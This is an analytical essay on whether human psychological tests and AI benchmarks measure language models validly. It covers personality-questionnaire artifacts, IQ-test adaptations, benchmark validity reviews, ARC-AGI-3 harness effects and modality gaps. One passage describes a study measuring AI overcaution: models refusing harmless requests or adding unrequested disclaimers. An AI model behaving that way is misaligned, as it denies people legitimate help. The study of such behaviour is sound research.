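It is hard to collect good evidence of how a man copes with daily life when he has spent decades in prison, where others decide when he eats and what he does. In *Moore*, the Supreme Court criticised Texas for relying on improvements the prisoner had made in prison. Experts therefore turn to relatives' memories and school records. Smith's school had classified him as "educable mentally retarded" in seventh grade, long before he had any reason to appear disabled. But American schools often based that label partly on IQ scores,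 as California's did before *Larry P.*, and Smith had scored 75 and 74 at school. Unless the school also observed how he coped outside the tests, a court that counts both the label and the scores may be counting the same evidence twice.

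## Can a test made for humans measure a language model?

Joseph Smith's IQ was hard to determine, but the Wechsler scales were at least made for test-takers like him, not for language models. Researchers have nevertheless given models intelligence tests, personality questionnaires and professional exams. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, compared the model's results on law and university entrance exams with those of human candidates. There is fairly strong evidence that personality questionnaires do not measure personality in models. That evidence is much less relevant to ability tests, which have other problems.

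### Reading a robot's pulse

Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait. They compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died.

They give two reasons. The first is a mismatch of population. Psychologists work out how each item relates to a trait from the answers of a particular group, such as English-speaking adults. A model does not belong to that group, so its answers may relate to the trait differently or not at all. The second is a mismatch of construct. Psychologists arrived at ideas like extraversion by studying differences among people, who have bodies and social lives. Models may vary in quite different ways, so an extraversion scale might have nothing to measure in them.

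Sühr and colleagues give an example from a questionnaire on the Big Five, the dimensions psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. One item, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, is supposed to reflect openness. Among 470 people, its loading on openness was 0.60, so openness explained 0.60², or 36 percent, of the variance in their answers to the item. The researchers then gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, with its answers set to vary at random. The loading was 0.25, so openness explained only 6 percent of the variance. They concluded that the item cannot be used to measure a model's personality.

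This example is weaker than it looks, because it compares 470 different people with one model answering 100 times. If one woman filled in the questionnaire on 100 evenings, her answers would vary with her mood and attention, and the loadings might be far from 0.60 even though the questionnaire could still describe her well. Sühr and colleagues also had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 always gave the same answer to them, and in a person such consistency would usually count in a questionnaire's favour. They acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable, but add that the questionnaire also failed when they created variation in other ways, such as telling the model to play different people.

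Their warning about average scores is more convincing. Suppose a model answers 4 ("agree a little") to every statement on a five-point scale. On half the items, agreement counts against the trait, so the examiner converts those 4s to 2s, and the average becomes 3. Human averages on the five traits range from 2.89 to 3.66, so a model that ignored every question would appear to have an ordinary human personality.

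### Scoring models on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human abilities according to a century of factor analysis and has shaped most modern intelligence tests. Kevin McGrew, the specialist who advised against averaging IQ scores, is a co-author.

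They divide intelligence into ten broad abilities worth 10 points each, and break these down into narrower abilities with example tasks. Anyone can score a system by hand or with existing benchmarks. These are their scores for two OpenAI models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
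| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are now old, so the table gives little information about what AI can do in late 2026. The method is still of interest because it partly avoids the objection about populations. GPT-5's total of 57 percent means that it earned 57 of the 100 points on a list of tasks. The total is not a rank among people, and nobody needs a norm sample to check whether a system can do a task.

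But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to know whether systems have the same underlying abilities as people or use other strategies to produce the same answers. A list of completed tasks can't show that. They would need evidence about how a model reached its answers, and here the objection about constructs fully applies. The two groups may disagree less than their papers suggest, since Olawale Salaudeen of MIT is an author of both papers.

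The total also depends on choices that don't follow from human intelligence theory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of competing definitions of AGI, describes fixing the ten abilities in advance as a strength, because a system can't pass by excelling at a few favourable ones. It distinguishes this from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests and weight the results. GPT-5 would score 63 percent (57 of 90 points) if long-term memory storage were left out, and 52 percent if it counted double.

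The list is also stricter than its definition of AGI. Auditory processing is worth 10 points and working memory for sounds another 2. A well-educated deaf adult would lose most of these 12 points, and so fall short of a standard meant to describe well-educated adults.

### Could the questionnaire be at fault?

In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) takes a middle position. When a human test gives incoherent results in a model, the researcher may have adapted it badly. Lin would keep the theoretical core of the construct, remove wording that only makes sense for humans, tie the items to a model's observable behavior, and then validate the new version from scratch.

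This might help with items like "I like to go to parties." A model can't go to parties, so its answer may not fit with its other answers even if it has a stable tendency to be sociable in conversation.

Lin's requirements depend on what the researcher wants to claim. A researcher who uses a model to sort survey answers into categories mainly has to show that the model agrees with human coders. Claiming that models have a psychological trait requires evidence about the structure of their answers, how they produce them and how the answers relate to other measures. Comparing a model's average with a human average also requires at least scalar invariance, which means that a model and a person with the same level of the trait have the same expected score.

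### Agreeing with opposite statements

The most thorough study of personality questionnaires uses the fact that agreement indicates more of a trait on some items and less of it on others. On a neuroticism scale, an anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". Someone who agrees with both is probably responding to the format rather than the content.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared them with 20,993 people. They assumed that, apart from random error, a test-taker's average answers are

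forward items: T + B

reverse items: 2m − T + B

Here T is the trait, B is a habit of choosing high or low numbers regardless of the statement, and m is the midpoint of the scale. If test-takers differ mainly in T, those with high averages on the forward items will have low averages on the reverse items, so the two averages will be negatively correlated. If they differ mainly in B, the correlation will be positive.

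Across the five traits, the correlation r ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. If T and B are independent, B accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the differences between test-takers. For neuroticism, r was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, so answering habits accounted for about 9 percent of the differences between people and 84 percent of those between models.

The models' scores clustered near the midpoint on all five traits, as they would if the content of the items had little effect on the answers. B could also dominate on a good test if developers trained all their models to have much the same personality, because T would then hardly vary. But in that case we would expect the models to score clearly high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism.

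The usual reliability check would not have revealed this. Meyer and colleagues also examined 24 scales and tasks about risk-taking. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how well items agree with one another, was between 0.85 and 0.96 for the models when all or nearly all the items pointed the same way. Most psychologists would consider that good. But alpha fell to around zero or below when the items were balanced.

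Meyer and colleagues found that some models lean towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, whereas earlier work, such as that of Dorner and colleagues in 2023, had described the problem as a bias towards agreeing. Most of the models Meyer and colleagues tested were fairly small models that anyone can download. The ten commercial models, which included versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, averaged about half as much bias as the others, but still more than twice as much as the average person. The bias may shrink further as models improve.

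*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, notes that Welzel's index of emancipative values lacks scalar invariance even among people. But the dispute over that index is mostly about whether loadings or intercepts differ somewhat between countries, and it is a much more basic problem when opposite statements correlate with the wrong sign.

### Do the scores match what models do?

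Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then looked at related behaviour. For sexism, they had the models write reference letters for men and women and counted stereotyped words. For racism, they compared the neighbourhoods the models recommended to white and Black users moving to American cities. For morality, they asked the models for advice on everyday dilemmas.

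Most models answered reworded items about as consistently as people did, but many changed their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options. One small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, kept only 19 percent of its answers on the sexism test.

The questionnaire scores correlated with one another as they do in people; models with higher sexism scores, for example, tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). But the scores had weak or negative correlations with behaviour, and models that scored low on racism tended to show more racial bias in their housing recommendations. One plausible explanation is that developers train models to reject offensive statements, which would make the questionnaire scores correlate without changing how a model writes a letter. Each construct had only one behavioural task, and the comparison covered only 16 models, so the study could have missed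 a modest positive correlation in some cases, though probably not a strong one.

These questionnaires were all made for people, so the mismatch might come from using human constructs. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested this by writing 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five consistent factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

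Contreras then collected 2,500 answers to ordinary user requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them. On average, the models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. The ratings were imperfect, but accurate self-descriptions would still have correlated with them at 0.55 or more. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but even self-described verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but the raters thought it slightly more guarded than average.

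Replacing the human constructs therefore did not solve the problem. The self-report format is a more likely cause. A person can answer a questionnaire by remembering how she has behaved, but each model here answered every item in a new conversation, with no record of its other conversations. The AI-specific tests that Sühr and colleagues want will probably have to observe behaviour instead of asking about it.

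### Intelligence tests without hands or forgetting

Researchers can't give a language model the whole Wechsler test. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024) describes an adaptation of the fourth adult edition that turned the verbal and working-memory items into written prompts and gave the visual items only to models that accept images. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) gave eleven subtests from the same edition to models from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the subtests came from the processing-speed section, where people mark or copy symbols with a pencil. The researchers then developed a separate test battery for AI.

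Without the speed section, the total score is no longer the Full Scale IQ that psychologists report for people. Keeping the section wouldn't help much, because a model's speed depends partly on the computers it runs on and can change from day to day.

Converting a subtest to text can change the test more than omitting the subtest would. In digit span, a person has to hold the list in mind, but a model still has the list in its input while it answers. Repeating forty digits correctly would therefore not show the exceptional memory that human norms would imply, since a person could do the same by reading from a written list. The written version no longer tests memory, so it is a modification rather than an accommodation.

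*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) adapts a test of spatial working memory by giving the model a written history of what has happened so far, and acknowledges that this removes the need to remember. The adapted test still measures the ability to select and update information and act on it. Results from such a test can be useful if researchers report them as measures of that ability and do not compare them with human memory scores.

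Visual puzzles keep more of their original form when the model receives them as images. *VRIQ* (2026) includes five kinds, among them matrices, rotated figures and odd-one-out problems. Three of the strongest models of mid-2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 53.1 percent overall and between 34.6 and 72.2 percent on the individual kinds. The overall score is not an IQ, despite the benchmark's name. It is also a poor summary because the results vary so much between kinds of puzzle, as with Ben's uneven scores.

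### Does the personality evidence apply to ability tests?

The failure of personality scales doesn't by itself discredit ability tests, because ability items have right answers. A model that always chooses option B on a five-option test gets 20 percent if the right answers are evenly spread, which is an obviously bad score. The same habit on a personality scale can produce a normal-looking profile. Answering habits still add some error to multiple-choice ability tests, but they can't explain a score of 95 percent.

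High scores can mislead for a different reason. Psychologists use false-belief tasks to study whether children understand other minds. The test-taker has to predict what a story character will think or do when she doesn't know that something has changed. Kosinski reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved these tasks about as well as a six-year-old. But Lin cites another study from that year in which GPT-4's accuracy on one version fell from 97.5 percent to zero when an object was *on* a box instead of *in* it.

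GPT-4 may have learned to handle one familiar type of story, like a pupil whose routine works only for the questions on the test. The 2024 result concerns an old model, and newer ones may handle such changes well. Researchers can test for this by changing details that should not affect the answer, or that should change it in a predictable way.

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people who do well on one subtest tend to do well on others. This might suggest that models have a general ability too. Sühr and colleagues reply that the shared factor might simply be how much computing power went into training. Both explanations could be true, because more training could itself produce a general ability.

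Experiments could help settle the matter, because researchers can alter a model in ways they can't alter a person. If further training on law questions alone raised a model's law score but no other scores, the gain would be in law rather than in general ability.

### Who are the "people"?

Checking for invariance requires a sample of test-takers, and researchers disagree about what counts as a sample of language models. One option is to treat each of the 100 runs of GPT-4 as a test-taker, but these runs differ only by chance.

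Another approach is to have one model play many people. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with the questionnaire answers of 272 real people. Each prompt contains one person's answers to one questionnaire, and the model fills in the others as that person. The resulting sample has plenty of variation, but it mainly shows what the model has learned about how human traits go together, which is a separate matter from the model's own personality.

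Meyer and colleagues, Jung and colleagues, and Contreras instead treat each model as one individual. This is closest to how psychologists test people, but models are not independent of one another. Sühr and colleagues note that a public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many derived from a few originals. Even models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

Survey researchers have a formula for this problem, which Didenko and colleagues cite. If a sample consists of groups of k similar members, and members of the same group correlate at ρ, then

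effective sample size = n / (1 + ρ(k − 1))

Suppose 56 models come from 14 families of four, and models in the same family correlate at 0.5. The effective sample size is then 56 / 2.5, or about 22. A single family can also strongly affect the results. When Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor's similarity to the original fell to 0.61. A similarity of 0.95 or more would indicate the same factor.

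No sample can represent all possible language models, including those that don't exist yet, but testing a narrower group is often enough. A hospital choosing among six models, for example, can test all six. A psychologist who wants to claim that language models have a trait called openness needs to know whether the models tested represent language models in general, and there is currently no agreed way to find out.

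### When a score is still a useful forecast

A score can predict behaviour even if it doesn't measure the trait it is named after. For example, the deaf girl's arithmetic score might predict her marks in a class taught through speech. With models, researchers have to check this for each use of a score. When the questionnaires on sexism and racism were checked, the models' scores did not predict their behaviour.

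Models that imitate particular people give a more mixed result. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave models a person's earlier survey answers and had them predict the person's other answers. Average accuracy over 17 tasks was between 68 and 72 percent, but on single questions the predictions mostly correlated with people's real answers at less than 0.30. A model can be fairly accurate despite these weak correlations if it gives everyone the typical answer. If 70 percent of people turn down a bet, predicting that everyone will turn it down is right 70 percent of the time but doesn't identify who will accept.

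Such predictions might therefore help a researcher estimate how a group will answer, but not decide which member to hire. Even the group estimates can be far off. In one task, every simulated person chose the option most likely to pay, while only 30 percent of the real people did. The simulated answers to personality questionnaires also failed tests of metric invariance in every comparison with people.

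A stable ranking of models is not enough to support a forecast either. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models short scenarios with two acceptable choices, and the ranking stayed roughly the same across topics, roles, languages and degrees of randomness. But they always presented each scenario's choices in the same order, and in 129 of the 141 scenarios they could classify, the choice that raised the score came second. A model that tended to pick the second option would therefore rank high under all these conditions. The researchers plan to repeat part of the study with the order reversed.

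Ability tests have a better chance of predicting performance on similar tasks, but professional examinations show how easily they can fail. A bar exam is a reasonable test of human candidates partly because someone who knows enough law to pass is unlikely to invent court cases. Models can know a great deal and still invent them, and Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom an American judge penalised for citing cases that AI had made up. Hendrycks and colleagues found the same combination in GPT-5, which scored 9 out of 10 for general knowledge and 0 out of 4 for avoiding invented facts. A law firm can test whether a newer model still invents cases by giving it some of the firm's own research tasks and checking the citations.

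## Do benchmarks measure the same ability in differently built AI systems?

Most people who choose between AI systems rely on published benchmarks rather than testing the systems on their own tasks. Researchers write these benchmarks for AI systems, which mostly avoids the problem of giving a machine a test designed for humans. But AI systems differ from one another in size, training data and the software that connects them to a test. Two systems can get the same score without having the same ability, even if both receive the questions as text.

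### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a small language model screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine experts read the 522 and kept 445. The review left out benchmarks that needed audio or video.

For each paper, an expert recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks and scoring rule it used, and what its makers claimed. GSM8K, for example, is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It consists of school word problems, and an answer counts as correct if it exactly matches the key.

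| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Makers defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Makers gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Answers had to be in a special format | 21.1% |
| Makers used statistical tests or error estimates to compare models | 16.0% |
| All items came from data that were easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Tasks were complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

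Nearly half of the definitions concerned ideas that researchers disagree about, such as harmlessness. The lack of error estimates is also a serious problem. A score of 80 percent on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a one-point lead over another model could easily be due to chance.

These percentages are approximate. When a second expert coded 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A paper that gives no evidence of validity may still describe a good benchmark, but its readers can't tell whether it does.

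Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations. One is to define the ability precisely and measure its components separately. Another is to keep anything else from affecting the score. A model that solves a math problem but puts the answer in the wrong format fails for a reason unrelated to mathematics, so they suggest testing formatting separately or allowing another try. They also recommend choosing items that represent the whole range of possible tasks, and reporting the limitations of reused material. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers.

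A benchmark could follow all this advice and still work differently in different models. Finding out requires results from many models.

### Separating ability from size

Sühr and colleagues suggested that benchmark scores may correlate only because some developers used more computing power in training. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to separate a model's abilities from its size, meaning its number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts).

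When children aged five to fifteen take spelling and arithmetic tests, the older children do better at both. The scores therefore correlate strongly, and a factor model will find one dominant factor that is mostly age. Similarly, Kearns found that an ordinary factor model fitted to AI benchmark scores yields a dominant factor that seems to represent model size.

Computer scientists have also used observational scaling laws, a method that compresses many benchmark scores into a few numbers that preserve most of the variation, then uses those numbers to predict scores on other tasks. The method doesn't allow for measurement error, so it counts a lucky score or the effect of a wrong answer key as ability. The main number again mostly reflects the system's size.

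Kearns combined the two methods in what he calls a structured capabilities model. In simplified form, with one ability, it has two equations:

F = c + b log(N) + u

Xᵢ = aᵢ + lᵢF + eᵢ

N is the number of parameters and F is the ability. The constant c sets the starting level, b is how much ability rises with size, and u is the part of the ability that size does not explain. Because of u, two models of equal size can differ in ability, and a small model with a high u can be better than a large one. The second equation is the factor model used for people, with benchmark tasks in place of subtests.

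He fitted this model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, using the parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks. It fitted better than the ordinary factor model after accounting for model complexity, and the dominant size factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law method.

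Better prediction on new tasks is good evidence that the estimated abilities do not just reflect quirks of the tasks he used. But the model gives every system the same loadings and intercepts, so it assumes the tasks work the same way for all of them. If some developers had trained their systems on similar tasks, those systems would get a higher u, which would look like greater ability. Developers of commercial systems also rarely publish parameter counts, which makes the method hard to apply to the systems most people use.

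### Benchmarks with the same label

Two tests of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Psychologists usually check a new test against an established one. Hardly any AI benchmark has been validated, so *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares whole groups of benchmarks instead.

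The researchers tested 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, using at most 1,000 items from each benchmark. They labeled the benchmarks themselves, based on how the makers described them. Each of the 17 capability benchmarks got one of four labels, such as reasoning or knowledge, and each of the 39 safety benchmarks got one of seven, such as bias. The researchers then ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated how well the rankings agreed.

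They also looked at single answers, using a model from item response theory:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

Here θ is the AI model's ability and d is the item's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers, the researchers fitted the formula twice, once with a single θ per AI model and once with a separate θ for each benchmark. They then checked which version better predicted answers they had held back. If separate θs predict better, the two benchmarks probably measure different things. The method assumes that each benchmark measures only one ability, which the researchers thought was probably untrue of some.

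Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. One reason may be that a label covers several different things. "Safety detection", for instance, includes one benchmark of "safety discrimination capabilities" and another that its makers call a content safety dataset. When two benchmarks agree weakly, a good result on one is poor evidence about the other, though neither is necessarily bad.

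BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups, is the clearest case of a misleading label. Developers often report accuracy on BBQ as their only measure of bias. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's ranking of models agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, and they note that Burnell and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2023. A plausible explanation is that a model has to work out what the short text in each question does and does not support, so better reasoning could raise its score without making it treat people more fairly.

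Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Those with different labels often ranked models as similarly as those with the same label, so a reasoning benchmark might agree with tests of knowledge as closely as with other reasoning benchmarks. Desai and colleagues suggest that the labels may not refer to distinguishable abilities. But the open models in their sample ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and such differences in size could also make the rankings agree. Children aged five to fifteen would likewise rank similarly in spelling and arithmetic, although these are different skills, because older children tend to be better at both. Repeating the analysis with models of similar size would show how much of the agreement comes from size.

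In some cases, benchmarks with the same kind of task or scoring also agreed more than benchmarks labeled as testing the same ability. If models score differently on a multiple-choice reasoning test than on one that requires written answers, the difference may therefore reflect how they handle the format.

### One score, two ways of reaching it

Correlations between benchmarks can't show that two models with equal scores are equally able. Suppose one developer tunes a model on thousands of old competition problems, while another tunes a model on textbooks from many fields. Both then take a mathematics benchmark with 100 questions. These are invented results:

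| Questions | Tuned on competitions | Tuned on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 in competition style | 48 | 35 |
| 50 in an unfamiliar style | 22 | 35 |
| Total | 70 | 70 |

An engineer whose problems look nothing like competition questions can expect the first model to solve 44 percent of them and the second 70 percent. The total score also depends on the mix of questions. With 80 competition questions and 20 others, the first model would score about 86 and the second would still score 70.

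This is differential item functioning, with models grouped by training data instead of people grouped by hearing. Analysts could look for it in the usual way if they knew what each model had trained on, but developers seldom disclose this in enough detail. Researchers can instead rewrite the questions. Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem drastically altered scores. If rewriting the questions lowers one model's score much more than another's, the model with the larger drop was probably relying more on familiar wording.

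Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, has offered a different defense of benchmarks, arguing that rankings can be stable even where the scores don't measure anything. If harder questions lower every model's score by ten points, the order stays the same, which is enough for a developer who only wants to know which of two training methods works better.

Desai and colleagues' results fit this view better for capability than for safety. Rankings on capability benchmarks agreed about equally well however the benchmarks were labelled, whereas a model could rank high on one bias benchmark and low on another. Even for capabilities, rankings are stable only if the models are similarly prepared for the questions. The two mathematics models above would change places if most of the questions were unfamiliar. A hospital also can't tell from a ranking whether the best model is good enough to use.

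### ARC-AGI-3 on two harnesses

Rankings and scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model the test, manages its memory and collects its answers. The largest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. A model plays unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

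In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on one harness and 99.9 percent on another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
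| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It supplies everything needed to solve a game, but between turns the model keeps only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. When the record grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

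OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3 percent with this harness and 38.3 percent with retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI did not report a score for each setting alone, so it is unclear which mattered more.

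The September results support OpenAI's explanation. Where Astra solved a game on both harnesses at the same effort level, it used 49 percent fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) with the Provider Adapter, as one would expect if it no longer had to repeat its reasoning. Extra effort also made a large difference on the Standard harness but almost none with the Provider Adapter. Oddly, Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low effort, though some of that difference may be chance because ARC Prize uses a single run for each score.

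### What each result can show

ARC Prize originally tested models only on a common harness. According to The Decoder, it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built software for a particular task. With one handwritten harness, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a game the harness's developers knew but 0 percent on an unfamiliar one.

Astra's Provider Adapter is different, because it contains no strategies for the games and the model did well on games that ARC Prize does not publish. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that any developer can use the same features. The 99.9 percent score is therefore a fair measure of how well a customer could do with Astra and OpenAI's recommended settings, and strong evidence that Astra can work out these games. The 62.7 percent score does not show that Astra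 was unable to solve the remaining games.

Comparing Astra with Sol requires the same harness for both. The Next Web admitted that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 percent, from a different harness, with Sol's 7.8 percent on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness, still a very large improvement over Sol.

But a shared harness isn't necessarily neutral. After OpenAI's July experiment, The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older interface for OpenAI's model that lacked features available for Claude. Even with equivalent interfaces, a harness that deletes reasoning would disadvantage a model trained to rely on that reasoning.

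OpenAI and ARC Prize drew different conclusions from the September results. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said Astra had saturated the benchmark at 99.9 percent. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was AGI, because the games are small and have fixed rules and goals. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness too.

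Comparisons with people are more complicated. ARC Prize found that Astra, when run with the Provider Adapter, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. But the baseline for each level is the median among players who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games, so 100 percent is not a typical human score.

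### Is managing memory part of the ability?

ARC Prize says that the games test four abilities, which do not include memory: exploring, building a model of how the game works, setting goals, and planning and carrying out actions. If these four abilities are the whole construct, a harness that erases what a model has worked out adds construct-irrelevant difficulty, and the Provider Adapter gives the more valid score. The human players had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had been thinking on the previous turn.

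But someone learning a new game also has to decide what to remember. The notes Astra wrote when using the Standard harness were compact records of objects, rules and plans, and writing them well required understanding the game. If ARC Prize wants to measure how well a model selects and records what it learns, the Provider Adapter does part of the task for the model, so it would be a modification rather than an accommodation.

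The case for treating memory as a means is stronger for the four abilities ARC Prize names. ARC Prize's view that an AGI should manage with its own notes is reasonable, but doing so is a further ability and ought to appear in the definition. ARC Prize could then test it separately, for instance by giving a model good notes from another player and measuring how much its score improves.

### What several models on both harnesses would reveal

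To find out whether the Standard harness ranks models fairly, researchers need scores from several models on both harnesses, not just Astra's, just as they compare the gains of different pupils to judge an accommodation. If one model rises from 30 to 75 percent with its provider's adapter and another rises from 45 to 60, their order reverses, which means the Standard harness was ranking them partly by how well they perform without their usual memory. If both had gained 20 points, either harness would give the same order.

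Several of the newest models score too high for such a comparison. ARC Prize's *Results*, with entries up to 20 November 2026, shows six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 96 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Models in the middle of the range, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 (72.44 percent) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (35 percent), would be more informative.

The list also gives only one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't name the harness. GPT-6's 99.95 percent matches its Provider Adapter result, while GPT-5.6's 7.78 percent comes from the Standard harness, so comparing the two scores repeats the mistake that The Next Web corrected. ARC Prize has promised to report both results with clear labels on its leaderboard.

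Even with both results, a reversed order could mean that one company has written better memory software, not that its model is better at the games. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing models anyone can download and run, giving each the same set of memory systems, switching retained reasoning and compaction on and off independently, and repeating every run several times. A model that led under all of the memory systems would probably be better at working out the games. If the lead depended on one memory system, a buyer would need to know whether that system comes with the product.

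## Does a capability score hold when the same problem arrives by another channel?

The deaf girl who fails the marble problem when she lip-reads it may solve it in writing. Many AI models can also take the same problem as typed text, as an image and often as speech. Researchers call the difference between a model's scores in two input channels the modality gap. It is easier to measure than a similar gap in a child, because a model can answer the same question twice in separate conversations without remembering the first attempt. In recent experiments, most models did worse when they received text as an image. But the gap ranged from nothing to more than 60 points, and much of it had little to do with reading.

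### How text, images and speech reach a model

A multimodal model, which accepts several kinds of input, has a language model at its centre. Typed text reaches the language model almost directly. Software splits the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a list of numbers for each token.

A separate network, the vision encoder, turns an image into visual tokens, and another component converts these into a form the language model can use. Speech can pass through an audio encoder in much the same way, or another program can transcribe it first, in which case the language model receives ordinary text without the tone of voice.

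The typed word "twelve" and a photograph of it reach a language model as different numbers. Training teaches the model that they mean the same thing, at least well enough to transcribe the photographed word. But the model learned most of its reasoning from text, so the photograph may not trigger the same reasoning.

Typed text can also distort a capability score. A model may receive "strawberry" as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as separate letters. In 2024, several leading models counted two Rs in the word. The correct answer required knowledge of how each token is spelled as well as the ability to count. An examiner can separate the two by typing spaces between the letters, which usually makes each letter its own token. If the model then answers three, it could already count.

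Current reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, usually get this question right, often by spelling the word out first. They may also have learned the answer from wide discussion of the example, so rare or invented words make a better test. The old mistake still shows that text scores, which researchers use as the standard for judging other channels, can also include construct-irrelevant difficulty.

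### Text turned into a picture

The simplest paired experiment takes a written question and shows the model a picture of it. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, did this with seven models and seven benchmarks. These are some of their results on GSM8K, the benchmark of school word problems, in percent:

| Model | All typed | All in the image | Typed instruction, problem in the image |
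|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 85.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 39.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 49.5 |

Two of the models scored much lower when the whole question was in the image, and the other three lost almost nothing. The strangest result is that Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 4.5 percent when the instruction was typed but solved nearly all the problems when the instruction was part of the image. It could evidently read the problems and do the arithmetic, so typing the instruction must have changed how it answered.

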